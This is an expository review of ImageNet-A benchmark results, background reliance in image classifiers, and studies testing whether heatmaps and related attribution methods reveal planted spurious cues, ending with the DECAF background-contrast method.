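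The gap between people and networks on ImageNet-A also doesn't measure how much better people are at recognizing objects in general, because Hendrycks and colleagues selected for it. They took photographs that the networks got wrong, then kept only the ones that people found clear.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

The best current models score well on ImageNet-A. The largest PE core model, introduced in *Perception Encoder* (2025), has the highest score in the table below, 92.6%, which is above the estimate for people. The table also draws on *IronViT* (2026), in which Huang, Hu and colleagues trained a network to imitate several others. All the scores are "zero-shot", meaning the model matches each photograph to the written names of the classes, without a classifier trained on ImageNet's labels.

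| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP, base | 76.2% | 45.1% | *Perception Encoder* |
| SigLIP 2, base | 78.2% | 55.0% | *Perception Encoder* |
| PE core, base | 78.4% | 62.4% | *Perception Encoder* |
| C-RADIOv4 | 81.1% | 80.9% | Huang and colleagues |
| IronViT, softmax version | 83.3% | 82.0% | Huang and colleagues |
| PE core, large | 83.6% | 90.2% | Huang and colleagues |
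| SigLIP 2, So400M | 83.8% | 85.6% | Huang and colleagues |
| DFN-H+ | 84.3% | 79.6% | *Perception Encoder* |
| SigLIP 2, giant | 85.0% | 90.5% | *Perception Encoder* |
| PE core, largest | 85.4% | 92.6% | *Perception Encoder* |

Several models score higher on ImageNet-A than on ImageNet. This is probably partly because ImageNet-A has 200 classes that are easy to tell apart, while ImageNet has 1,000, including many similar dog breeds.

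ImageNet-A still separates models that score about the same on ImageNet. The base versions of SigLIP 2 and PE core are 0.2 points apart on ImageNet and 7.4 points apart on ImageNet-A. *DINOv3* (2025) reports similar gaps with a different procedure, in which researchers freeze a network and train a simple classifier on top of it with ImageNet's labels. AIMv2 and EVA-CLIP then tie at 87.9% on ImageNet but score 74.5% and 81.6% on ImageNet-A. Franca, a network pretrained without labels, is 4.5 points behind PE core on ImageNet and 32.5 points behind on ImageNet-A.

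ImageNet-A is less useful for comparing the very best models. The large PE core scores 89.0% in *Perception Encoder* and 90.2% in the test by Huang and colleagues, so a difference of about a point between two papers may reflect only the test procedure. Some of the labels are also wrong. For *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021), ten volunteers checked the whole dataset and discarded 127 images, or 1.7%. Some showed objects from several classes, such as a pug with a Rottweiler. In others, the volunteers could not find the object even when they knew the label. One image labeled "ambulance" contains no ambulance, and one labeled "cucumber" shows a pair of eyeshades. Such images hardly mattered when classifiers scored 2%, but they could account for almost a quarter of the errors of a model that gets 7.4% of the dataset wrong.

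High scores may also partly reflect memorization. In 2021, Li and colleagues warned that training pictures gathered from the internet could come from the same sources as the photographs in ImageNet-A. The PE core models have since been trained on 5.4 billion web images.

However, a large and varied training set does not guarantee a good score. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) compared 22 models, including six versions of "robust CLIP". These are versions of CLIP, a network trained on captioned web images, that were trained further to withstand tiny pixel changes made by an attacker. The six versions averaged 34.2% on ImageNet-A, less than standard CLIP. The ResNet-50 that Hendrycks and colleagues tested also lost accuracy after this kind of training.

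### Feeders, snow and radiating lines

None of these scores measure how much of the difficulty comes from backgrounds. Hendrycks and colleagues described the mistakes they kept seeing in tens of thousands of candidate photographs. Some fit the description of a background cue very well. Networks associated hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds, snow with shovels, wood with nails, and leafy branches with capuchin monkeys.

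Other mistakes had more to do with colour and texture, as in some of the dragonfly pictures. Hendrycks and colleagues checked this for one photograph that a network had labelled "banana" with high confidence. When they changed the colours, the network gave the right answer. A third group of mistakes came from applying a visual pattern too broadly. Classifiers labelled thin radiating lines as a harvestman, a long-legged relative of spiders, and bicycles or plain circles as tricycles.

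Networks labelled a swimming alligator as a cliff, a lynx or a fox squirrel in different pictures. It's hard to see what stable cue, in the background or anywhere else, would produce all three labels.

Hendrycks and colleagues printed heatmaps next to some of these examples, which make the background explanation look more certain than it is. They reported no count of how often the maps highlighted the background and no test of whether the highlighted region caused the error. It's also not entirely clear what the maps show. Basart says they come from Grad-CAM, but describes gradients traced back to the image, with blue for negative influence. Grad-CAM as Selvaraju and colleagues defined it stops at the last convolutional layer and discards negative values.

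Li and colleagues used heatmaps more systematically. They drew 100 photographs at random from ImageNet-A and applied Grad-CAM to a ResNeXt-50, a relative of ResNet-50. The network labelled six of the photographs correctly. For about 70% of the misclassified images, they judged by eye that the map for the predicted label did not overlap the object. In one example, the network labelled a stingray "volcano" with a confidence of 0.88, and the map highlighted the stingray's surroundings.

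This is suggestive, but it assumes that the heatmaps are faithful, so it can't also be evidence that they are. Caution is also needed because a map for the correct label can look reassuring even when the network gets the photograph wrong. Li and colleagues found that maps for the correct labels often highlighted the right region. For a garter snake that the network had labelled "stone wall", the map for "garter snake" fell on the snake, although the network gave that label a probability of 0.0005.

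### Cutting the surroundings away

The better evidence from Li and colleagues comes from changing the classifier's input. They suspected that ImageNet-A is hard partly because its backgrounds are large, cluttered or unusual. For instance, many of its foxes are tiny, and some of its stingrays lie on a shore. If backgrounds are part of the problem, a system that first finds the object and then labels only that region should do better.

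Li and colleagues tested this with Faster R-CNN, an object detector that proposes rectangular regions that might contain an object and then labels each one. They trained it on ImageNet pictures with bounding boxes and took the label of its most confident detection as the answer for the whole photograph. They lacked the resources to train a detector around EfficientNet-B7, the strongest classifier they used, so they used another detector to propose 20 regions and EfficientNet-B7 to label them. In a separate experiment, the ten volunteers cropped each photograph to a rectangle around the object, and the classifiers labelled the crops.

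| Classifier | Whole photograph | As part of a detector | Cropped by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.0% | 10.2% | 25.2% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 5.9% | 22.3% | 34.8% |
| SE-ResNeXt-101 | 14.2% | 22.2% | 38.0% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 38.1% | 45.7% | 49.3% |
| EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp training | 44.7% | 54.0% | 59.6% |

Every classifier improved. The detectors used larger input images than the first three classifiers in the table, but the difference in size explains little of the gain. With the larger input and no detector, ResNet-50 reached 3.9% and ResNeXt-101 reached 7.4%. Training a detector also changes the network and gives it the locations of objects. The EfficientNet rows are therefore more informative, because the classifier stayed the same and only its input changed.

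However, cropping removes the surroundings and also enlarges the object, because the classifier stretches every input to a fixed size. Li and colleagues separated the two effects by sorting the crops into five size groups and shrinking the input for each group, so that the object stayed about as large as in the whole photograph. ResNet-50 then classified 16.9% of the crops correctly, compared with 25.2% when they were stretched. Li and colleagues attribute the first 16.9 points mainly to removing the background and the other 8.2 to enlarging the object.

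Enlarging a photograph improves accuracy most when the object in it is small. In 868 photographs, the object's longer side was at most an eighth as long as the picture's. ResNet-50 labelled 7.6% of these correctly at their original size and 27.5% at twice that size. A classifier may therefore mislabel a distant fox because the fox covers too few pixels, whatever the background.

The 16.9-point gain is probably somewhat too high. ResNet-50 starts at zero because of the filter, so almost any change to the picture or the network can only raise its score. The retrained ResNet-50 of Hendrycks and colleagues got 2.2% without any cropping, and a larger input alone added 3.9 points. The experiment also has no control that alters the photograph as much but keeps the surroundings. But the filter had already tried ten crops of every photograph without success, and EfficientNet-B7, which had no role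 in the filtering, gained 11 points from the hand-made crops. The surroundings therefore very likely account for a good part of the errors.

It is less clear whether these errors show background reliance of the kind where a classifier uses grass to recognize a cow. The surroundings of an object in ImageNet-A often include other objects, and a classifier that names one of them may have recognized it correctly, so it has not necessarily learned a spurious cue. Cropping removes familiar scenery, misleading scenery and other objects all at once, so it can't separate their effects.

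Many errors also remain after cropping, and even the best classifier in the table got 40% of the crops wrong. Li and colleagues then built ImageNet-A-Plus, a set of 3,286 images that excludes the photographs with the smallest objects and any whose crop ResNet-50 could recognize. They trimmed the remaining images so that the object filled about as much of the picture as is normal for its class in ImageNet. The best classifier scored 49.6% on these images, up from 35.5% on the untrimmed versions. Two trained annotators scored 79.5% and 76.7% on a sample of 600, while two others had failed the qualifying test. With so little background left, the remaining difference must come largely from the objects themselves, such as odd angles or something covering part of the object.

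### What an error leaves open

Cropping shows what matters on average over thousands of photographs, but we can't tell what caused a particular error from the wrong label alone. The stingray misclassified as a volcano was in an unfamiliar setting, but it may also have been small, partly buried, or seen from a strange angle.

*ImageNet-E* (2023) raises a similar objection to ObjectNet, a dataset in which workers photographed objects in prescribed poses. When accuracy drops on these pictures, the cause may be the pose or some other difference between the new and old photographs. *ImageNet-E* therefore edits ImageNet pictures, changing properties such as background complexity and object size.

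Hendrycks and colleagues argue that their filter removes images that a network can solve with simple spurious cues. It does remove such images. For example, a ResNet-50 that labels any grassy scene "cow" will classify a cow on grass correctly, so the filter removes that photograph. But the filter also removes photographs of cows that the network recognized by shape, because it removes images that the network classifies correctly for any reason. The remaining photographs are therefore a mixture of images that a ResNet-50 gets wrong for different reasons.

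*Natural Adversarial Objects* applies the same idea to object detectors, using 7,936 unedited photographs that leading detectors misclassify with high confidence. Replacing the backgrounds had little effect on the detector examined, which depended on the pixels inside the object's bounding box and was overly sensitive to local texture. Detectors learn to separate objects from their surroundings, so the result may not carry over to classifiers, but it shows that models can fail on a set of natural adversarial examples for reasons other than the background.

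A good score on ImageNet-A is just as ambiguous. The retrained ResNet-50 scored 2.2% on ImageNet-A, while *DINOv3* reports 81.7% for the giant DINOv2. Yet the background gap of the large DINOv2 is only 0.7 points smaller than that of the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50. The comparison is rough because the two DINOv2 networks differ in size, but such unequal improvements are hard to explain if both tests mainly measure reliance on the background. A model can do well on ImageNet-A because it handles small objects and odd angles better, while still relying on the background as much as before.

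Despite these criticisms, ImageNet-A has the advantage of using real photographs, without the cut edges, leftover grass or implausible scenes, such as trucks at sea, that background swaps can produce. This makes it a useful second test for methods that do well on background swaps, such as classifiers that mask out the surroundings, and a natural source of pictures for studying whether explanations help people foresee a classifier's errors. It remains a poor guide to how often such errors happen, because for every dragonfly photograph in the dataset, Hendrycks and colleagues passed over about a thousand others.

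## Whether heatmaps reveal a background cue that was planted

When a network labels a stingray "volcano", nobody knows for certain which pixels caused the error, so a heatmap of it can't be marked right or wrong. To get around this, researchers plant a cue by editing the training images so that an added feature predicts the label. They train a classifier on these images and check that it uses the feature, so they know roughly which area a faithful heatmap should highlight. However, a planted cue may be stronger or more conspicuous than the cues that classifiers pick up from ordinary photographs.

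### Birds on sky, dogs in bamboo

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, planted a cue that filled the whole background. They took about 5,000 photographs each of birds and dogs, and pasted every bird onto sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. When a small convolutional network trained on these images was given backgrounds with no animal, it classified 97% of them as the animal paired with that background in training.

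The network can therefore classify images from the background alone. It may also have learned to recognise the animals, since either cue would have been enough to classify the training images. Testing it on pictures of birds in bamboo would have settled this, but the paper reports accuracy only for empty backgrounds and for animals on their matching backgrounds.

Adebayo and colleagues then applied 15 attribution methods to 190 images and compared the maps with two masks that represent a correct answer. The strict mask is white over the background and black over the animal. The relaxed mask multiplies the strict one by the map that the same method produces for the background without the animal. If $m$ is 1 on the animal and 0 elsewhere, and $E(b)$ is the method's map for the empty background, the masks are

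$$G_{\text{strict}} = 1-m, \qquad G_{\text{relaxed}} = (1-m)\odot E(b)$$

where $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. To compare a map with a mask they used SSIM, the structural similarity index, a standard measure of how alike two images look. It combines the means $\mu$, variances $\sigma^2$ and covariance $\sigma_{xy}$ of the two images' pixel values, usually within small windows:

$$\text{SSIM}(x,y) = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + c_1)(2\sigma_{xy}+c_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+c_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+c_2)}$$

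The small constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ prevent division by zero. Identical images score 1, and random noise scored almost exactly 0 against the maps in this experiment. The table gives the results for eight of the methods.

| Method | Strict mask | Relaxed mask |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Gradient | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.82 |
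| PatternAttribution | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| VarGrad | 0.075 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad squared | 0.063 | 0.89 |

All 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98 on the relaxed mask, and between 0.063 and 0.70 on the strict mask. VarGrad, which adds noise to the image many times and maps how much the gradient varies, ranked first on the relaxed mask but second to last on the strict one. This is probably because a high score on the strict mask requires a map that highlights the whole sky evenly, while a VarGrad map may have only a few hot spots. Such a map isn't necessarily wrong, since a network could well recognise sky from a few patches.

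The relaxed mask solves this problem but makes the test much easier to pass, because each method is scored against its own maps. The mask still penalises heat on the animal, but elsewhere it only requires the map to look the same with and without the animal. A method that traced the edges in any picture would pass. Guided Backpropagation comes close to doing this. It scored 0.82, yet in another experiment in the same paper its maps hardly changed when the researchers reset a network's upper layers to random values. The paper also gives no mask scores for a network trained on ordinary backgrounds, so we don't know how high a method would score with no planted cue. The results do support the more modest conclusion that most of these maps put a good deal of heat on a background that is sufficient for the answer.

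### Fifty-four quality testers

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether people could use such maps. They trained a ResNet-50 to recognise ten dog breeds and gave each breed its own background, such as a canyon for beagles, a highway for pugs and snow for Great Pyrenees. The 54 participants, most of whom had some experience with machine learning, acted as quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs, predicted labels and heatmaps, and rated whether the model was ready for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings, with the means in brackets.

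| Heatmap | Ordinary model | Model with planted backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4 (3.88) | 2 (2.35) |
| SmoothGrad | 4 (3.77) | 2 (1.98) |
| Integrated Gradients | 3 (2.81) | 3 (3.05) |

People rated the defective model lower than the ordinary one when they saw gradient or SmoothGrad maps, though some still recommended it. They rated it slightly higher than the ordinary one when they saw Integrated Gradients maps. Integrated Gradients also had the best score on the strict mask in the bird and dog experiment, so a good match with a mask does not guarantee that people will notice the defect.

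Most participants noticed that the defective model's heatmaps didn't highlight what they expected, but they rejected it less firmly than they rejected a model trained on random labels. The random-label model made obvious mistakes, and participants mostly cited its wrong labels as their reason. The model with planted backgrounds had learned from pictures like those participants saw, so its labels probably revealed little about the defect. The study also had no group that saw the pictures and labels without heatmaps, so some of the distrust may have come from seeing dogs in odd places.

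### Comparing two networks instead of using a mask

Yang and Kim trained two networks on the same collages, one to name the object and the other to name the scene. They compared the two networks' maps, so they did not need to draw a correct map. In this dataset, BAM, the objects are a third to half the size of the scene and appear at random positions. Yang and Kim left out scenes that already contained an object of one of the ten kinds.

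For the scene network, a map that highlights a pasted dog hides the reliance on the background. But it isn't enough to ask for low heat on the dog, since a useless method that gave every pixel zero would pass. Yang and Kim therefore compare the average heat $g(f,x)$ on the object's pixels across networks $f$ or images $x$. Their model contrast score is

$$\text{MCS} = \overline{g(f_{\text{object}},x)} - \overline{g(f_{\text{scene}},x)}$$

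where the bars denote averages over correctly classified images. A high score means that the method gives the object more heat when the network has to name it.

The input dependence rate uses only the scene network. It is the share of images in which the object gets less heat than the scenery it covers would get. It is reasonable to expect this on average, because removing the object made the network more confident in 86.7% of the images it had classified correctly. A third measure, the input independence rate, uses a dog whose pixels the researchers have adjusted so that adding it to a scene barely changes any of the network's class scores. The rate is the share of images in which adding this dog changes the average heat in the region it covers by less than 10%.

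| Measure | Best methods | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| Model contrast score | TCAV, then Grad-CAM | The plain gradient did poorly |
| Input dependence rate | Grad-CAM and the plain gradient | Random regions score about 50% |
| Input independence rate | Grad-CAM and the plain gradient | Most other methods gave the dog much more heat in over 80% of images |

TCAV measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept that the user defines with example pictures. It describes a whole class instead of one image, so the last two measures don't apply to it. Grad-CAM did well on all three measures, but it was not among the 15 methods in the bird and dog experiment. Guided Backpropagation showed the dog's outline almost regardless of which network it explained.

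Another BAM experiment varied the strength of the cue. When dogs appeared only in bamboo forests during training, the scene network recognised 97% of bamboo forests with a dog and 78% without one. When dogs appeared in all ten kinds of scene, the figures were 95% and 93%, so the dog had little effect. Between these extremes, Grad-CAM's heat on the dog closely followed the dog's measured effect, while most other heatmaps changed much less. This is better evidence of faithfulness than a single comparison, because the heat has to rise and fall with the network's reliance on the cue. The images are still collages, though, and Yang and Kim present the test as an easy one. A method that fails it will probably fail on harder cases, but one that passes may still fail on real photographs.

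### When the user doesn't know what to look for

In all these experiments, the researchers knew the cue before they looked at a heatmap. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked whether explanations help someone who doesn't know the cue. They used hand X-rays sorted by bone age, knee X-rays sorted by arthritis severity, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They planted a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background in the pictures of a single class.

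They tested whether a network relied on the cue by adding it to images that the network had assigned to other classes and counting how often the prediction switched to the cue's class. They labeled a network defective if its prediction switched more than 85% of the time and normal if it switched less than 10% of the time. This test is stricter than measuring accuracy on empty backgrounds, because the cue has to outweigh everything else in the picture.

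The paper again uses SSIM to compare maps, this time from both kinds of network:

| Measure | What it compares | What a high value means |
|---|---|---|
| Known-cue detection | The defective network's map of an image with the cue, and a mask of the cue | The map finds the cue |
| Cause for concern | Both networks' maps of an image without the cue | The user has nothing to notice |
| False alarm | Both networks' maps of an image with the cue | The map can't tell the networks apart |

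A variant of the false-alarm measure compares the normal network's map with the mask of the cue. It supplies the control that was missing from the bird and dog experiment. These are the scores against the mask when the cue was a tag:

| Method | Bone age, relies on tag | Bone age, ignores tag | Dogs, relies on tag | Dogs, ignores tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
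| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The columns for defective networks show high scores, but for dogs, the maps of a network that ignored the tag matched the mask nearly as well, and its gradient maps matched it even better. SSIM may be part of the reason. A tag is small, so the mask is black almost everywhere, and any map with little heat will resemble it. Whatever the cause, a high score against a mask means little unless it is compared with a normal network's score.

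When the cue was a blurred background, scores for the defective networks fell to between 0.13 and 0.35. A blur has a location, so a heatmap could in principle mark it, but none of the four methods did so reliably.

The cause-for-concern results are harder to interpret than the paper suggests. For the tag cue, three of the four methods scored between 0.32 and 0.42, which the paper's rule of thumb classes as mostly weak similarity. So the defective network's maps looked different from the normal network's, even for images without the tag. However, a user normally has only one network and can't make this comparison, and the difference doesn't reveal what is wrong. The paper's user study provides stronger evidence on unknown cues.

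In it, 200 people rated dog-breed classifiers on the same scale from 1 to 5. The researchers told one group about possible spurious cues and left the other uninformed. Some participants saw no explanation at all. Others saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores or the training images with the most influence on the prediction. The median ratings were:

| Explanation | Normal, uninformed | Normal, informed | Defective, uninformed | Defective, informed |
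|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Uninformed participants gave the defective model a median rating of 4 without an explanation and 3 with one. The middle of the scale is 3, and only informed participants with TCAV scores gave a median below that. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is effective when the user doesn't know the cue. That is fair if "effective" means that people reject the model, but it understates the effect of explanations on their confidence in it.

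TCAV helped informed users because they could see a score for the cue itself. But someone has to think of testing "hospital tag" first, and in the bone-age experiments the scores for other concepts did not reveal the problem. Some methods find candidate concepts by automatically segmenting the images, but this isolated the tag in only a quarter of the examples tested and failed for the stripes and the blur.

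The 2022 results are compatible with those of 2020. In 2020, the researchers knew the cue, it filled the background, and every picture they explained contained it. Under similar conditions in 2022, maps of the defective networks also highlighted visible cues. The negative conclusion applies mainly to people who suspect nothing and to cues that are hard to see, and even in 2020 the 54 testers were undecided. Heatmaps are therefore more useful for checking a suspected cue than for finding an unknown one. For such a check, Adebayo and colleagues advise choosing pictures that contain the cue and computing the map for the class associated with it.

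Neither paper tests whether uninformed users can spot a swapped background better with heatmaps than a control group can without them. The 2022 study dropped the swapped backgrounds from the dog pictures. The husky experiment comes closest, but it had no control group.

### Cues that are missing, conspicuous or mixed together

Sometimes the picture doesn't contain the cue. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, trained a network to tell sheep from cows using pictures in which only the sheep had a red square in the corner. The network then often labelled sheep without a square as cows. For one of these sheep, Grad-CAM mainly highlighted the animal. It could not have highlighted the cause of the error, which was the absence of the square. The same problem arises if a classifier that relies on grass fails to recognise a cow on a beach.

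Bacha and George look for the cause in the training images instead. For a training image $z$ and a test image $z'$, they calculate how the loss $L$, the network's error on an image, would change with each of the network's weights $\theta$, and measure how well the two sets of changes align:

$$S(z,z') = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta L(z),\, \nabla_\theta L(z')\big)$$

They then take the derivative of $S$ with respect to each pixel of the training image. For the mislabelled sheep, the most influential training image was a sheep with a red square, and the map highlighted the square. In a separate check on small photographs, they kept only the top 10% of pixels in influential training images and trained the network for one more step on each. The loss on the test image fell by 0.156 on average, compared with 0.083 when they kept a random 10%. The method therefore finds pixels that matter in training,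 although a bright red square is one of the easiest planted cues to find.

Conspicuous cues may make explanation methods look better than they are. *Feature salience* (2026) argues that heatmaps tend to highlight whatever stands out, whether or not it helps to predict the label, and recommends planting features that blend into their surroundings. That tendency could also explain why heatmaps of normal networks resembled the tag mask so closely.

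Heatmaps also show where a cue is but not what it is. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) gives the example of a background texture and a colour cast, which occupy the same pixels. The sky and bamboo network might have used only the colours blue and green, and a perfect score on either mask would not have shown this. The study recommends computing attributions in a deeper layer, where separate channels may respond to the two cues, and then grouping images with similar attributions.

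### Ranking regions over a whole dataset

People usually inspect heatmaps one at a time. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, instead use a statistical test called OSCAR on a whole test set. It compares the network being audited with two others. One does the same task but was trained on balanced data, and the other predicts the suspected shortcut, such as a person's gender. OSCAR divides every image into the same regions, ranks them by average heat and takes each region's median rank over all images.

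If the audited network uses gender to predict hair colour, its ranking should resemble the gender network's ranking in ways that the balanced network's ranking doesn't account for. OSCAR therefore predicts the first two rankings from the balanced one by linear regression and correlates what is left over:

$$\rho = \text{corr}(e_{\text{audited}},\, e_{\text{gender}})$$

where $e$ is the leftover part for each region. A region's score is the product of its two leftovers after standardisation, so a high score marks a region that contributes strongly to the correlation.

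Achara and colleagues trained networks to classify hair colour on 10,000 photographs of faces. All but 50 showed a blond woman or a man who was not blond. The correlation was between 0.85 and 0.97, depending on the type of network and the choice of regions, and it fell as they added more exceptions to the training data. The highest-scoring regions were mostly in the lower part of the face.

They then intervened in the network, damping the regions linked to gender and amplifying those linked to the task. Worst-group accuracy for a ResNet-50 rose from 20.8% to 74.8%. When they shuffled the region scores, it averaged 21.1%. The intervention is more convincing than the correlation because it shows that the regions affect the output. The results were much weaker on chest X-rays, where one network improved from 25.9% to 30.3% and another got slightly worse.

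OSCAR can work even when people can't see the cue, but someone still has to name the attribute and have labels for it. The images also have to be aligned, as cropped faces and medical scans are. The method doesn't carry over easily to swapped backgrounds, because in ordinary photographs a fixed region might contain a cow in one image and grass in the next.

### When the same region helps and hurts

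A heatmap gives each region one number, but the region's effect can depend on what else is visible. Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera (2026), in *Seeing Through Distractions*, examine this problem for Shapley values, the quantities that SHAP estimates. Let $v(T)$ be the score for a class when only the regions in $T$ are visible and a mask hides the rest. Adding region $D$ changes the score by

$$\Delta_D(T) = v(T\cup D) - v(T)$$

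The Shapley value averages this change over many choices of $T$, from an empty picture to one with everything except $D$. Suppose a fully masked picture scores 0, the background alone 3, the object alone 9 and the two together 8. Adding the background raises the score by 3 when the picture is empty but lowers it by 1 when the object is already there. The background's Shapley value is the average of these two changes, 1, so the map shows it as helpful although it lowers the score of the complete picture.

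Nagarajan and colleagues compare this with the least core, another rule from game theory for dividing the total score among regions. It gives each region $i$ a share $x_i$, so that the shares add up to the score of the complete picture, and every group of regions $S$ must receive at least what it scores on its own, less an allowance $\varepsilon$ that is as small as possible:

$$\sum_{i\in S} x_i \ge v(S) - \varepsilon$$

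If $S$ is everything except $D$, this means the share of $D$ can exceed its effect on the complete picture by at most $\varepsilon$. In the invented example, the least core also gives the background 1, but the two rules can differ when there are more regions.

The Shapley value and the least core did differ in an experiment with a planted red marker. The marker appeared on all training pictures of dogs, 30% of cat pictures and no bird pictures. In cat pictures, it raised the score for "cat" when little else was visible and lowered it when there was already strong evidence of a cat. For most of 100 cat pictures, the Shapley value gave the marker more credit than the least core did.

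Nagarajan and colleagues looked for the same pattern in unedited photographs, using Salient ImageNet, a dataset that links ImageNet classes to visual features, including spurious ones. They analysed 354 regions for a ResNet-50 and 108 for a vision transformer. In one photograph of a flagpole, adding the flag to an already convincing part of the picture lowered the "flagpole" score from 9.87 to 7.05, but the flag's credit was 3.76 under the Shapley value and 1.77 under the least core. In a similar test on a picture of a stove, adding the fire lowered the score from 9.00 to 7.80, but the fire's credit was 3.60 under the Shapley value and 0.85 under the least core.

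The researchers kept only regions whose effect changed from positive to negative as more of the picture became visible, so these counts don't show how common the pattern is. The Shapley value is correct as an average, but it misleads a user who takes the red patch on the flag to mean that the classifier would be less sure of the flagpole without the flag. Even the least core gives the flag a positive number here, so the user couldn't spot the mistake from either map. Both maps also rely on masked pictures, and hiding a region can affect a classifier differently from replacing it with other scenery.

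## Tracing a classifier's response to a changed background

Two studies from 2026 compare the same object on two real backgrounds instead of masking the scenery. DECAF tracks how the background effect arises as the two images gradually come into view, while Inference Dynamics tracks how it arises through the layers of the network.

### Revealing two images side by side

Lei You (2026), in *DECAF*, uses pairs of ImageNet-9 images that show the same object. In $x^+$ the background comes from the object's own class, and in $x^-$ it comes from a random class. If $q$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the true class, the background effect, here called the final contrast, is

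$$d = q(x^+) - q(x^-)$$

The reveal begins with a blurred average of the two images and changes it step by step into each of them. At stage $t$, which runs from 0 to 1, the response is

$$r(t) = q(x^+(t)) - q(x^-(t))$$

The response is zero at the start, when the two pictures are identical, and equals $d$ at the end. DECAF sorts the responses along the way by comparing them with $d$. If $d$ is at least 0.02 in size, a response with the same sign as $d$ counts as evidence and one with the opposite sign as contradiction. If $d$ is smaller than that, the background has practically no final effect, and every response counts as fragility. With $s$ for the sign of $d$, and $a$ equal to 1 if $|d| \ge 0.02$ and 0 otherwise, the formulas are

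$$e = a\max(s\,r,0), \qquad c = a\max(-s\,r,0), \qquad f = (1-a)\,|r|$$

Averaging each over the stages gives the scores $E$, $C$ and $F$, which add up to the average size of the response. The following example uses invented numbers and, for simplicity, four equally weighted stages.

| Image pair | Responses, last one is $d$ | Evidence | Contradiction | Fragility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
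| A | −0.10, 0.06, 0.20, 0.30 | 0.140 | 0.025 | 0 | 0.165 |
| B | −0.25, −0.20, −0.11, 0.10 | 0.025 | 0.140 | 0 | 0.165 |
| C | 0.20, 0.25, 0.20, 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.165 | 0.165 |

The total is the same for all three pairs, although the classifier behaves very differently on them. For pair C, the background matters only while the picture is incomplete.

The word "evidence" is a little misleading, because a background that lowers the probability of the true class can get as much evidence as one that raises it. Exchanging the two images reverses the sign of $d$ and of every response, so all three scores stay the same.

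Lei You first tested the scores on rendered scenes with a known cue. Networks learned to name an object's shape while the colour of the wall behind it also predicted the label. Across 52 saved versions of these networks, the evidence for the wall minus the evidence for the shape correlated at 0.936 with the accuracy lost when the link between wall colour and label was reversed.

### Seventy-two classifiers on ImageNet-9

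The audit on ImageNet-9 covers 24 ready-made ImageNet classifiers and 48 networks that Lei You trained on the nine classes. You trained six designs twice on each of four kinds of image: originals, objects on random backgrounds, objects on backgrounds from the next class, and objects alone. These 48 networks should therefore differ widely in how much they use the background. The image-by-image comparisons use 32 of the 72 classifiers and 768 objects.

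A pair counts as showing background reliance if the classifier is right with the same-class background, and switching to the random background either changes its answer or lowers the true class's probability by at least 0.20. The study uses the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) to measure how well a score identifies these pairs. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen pair with background reliance scores higher than a randomly chosen pair without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

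The other behaviour is hidden sensitivity, in which the final contrast is below 0.02 but blurring, noise or similar damage to the background changes the answer or shifts the probability by at least 0.20.

| Score | AUROC, background reliance | AUROC, hidden sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the final contrast | 0.960 | 0.316 |
| Total response | 0.900 | 0.433 |
| Evidence | 0.930 | |
| Fragility | | 0.878 |
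| SmoothGrad heat where the images differ | | 0.635 |

The plain final contrast detects background reliance slightly better than DECAF's evidence because that reliance is defined by what changes between the two finished images. The contrast misses a perfect score partly because it ignores the direction of the change, and because a small drop can be enough to change the answer. Anyone who has both images and wants to know whether this swap matters can run the classifier twice and subtract one output from the other, while DECAF needs 18 runs for its nine stages.

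The fragility result looks more impressive, but the description of the test doesn't match its numbers. Lei You describes comparing pairs whose final contrast is below 0.02. For such pairs, fragility equals the total response by definition, so the two should have tied instead of scoring 0.878 and 0.433. The calculation most likely also included pairs with a larger contrast. Those pairs can't count as hidden sensitivity, and DECAF automatically gives them a fragility of zero. SmoothGrad doesn't use the final contrast, so some of DECAF's lead over it would then come from ruling out those pairs.

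Another test compares cases that have different behaviours but nearly equal total responses. It adds a third behaviour, in which a background from the next class makes the classifier switch to that class. In 96.4% of 8,289 matched comparisons, with totals at most 5% apart, the largest of the three DECAF scores corresponded to a behaviour that was present. Total response was correct in 35.0%, about the same as guessing among three options, because a single number gives no basis for choosing one behaviour over another.

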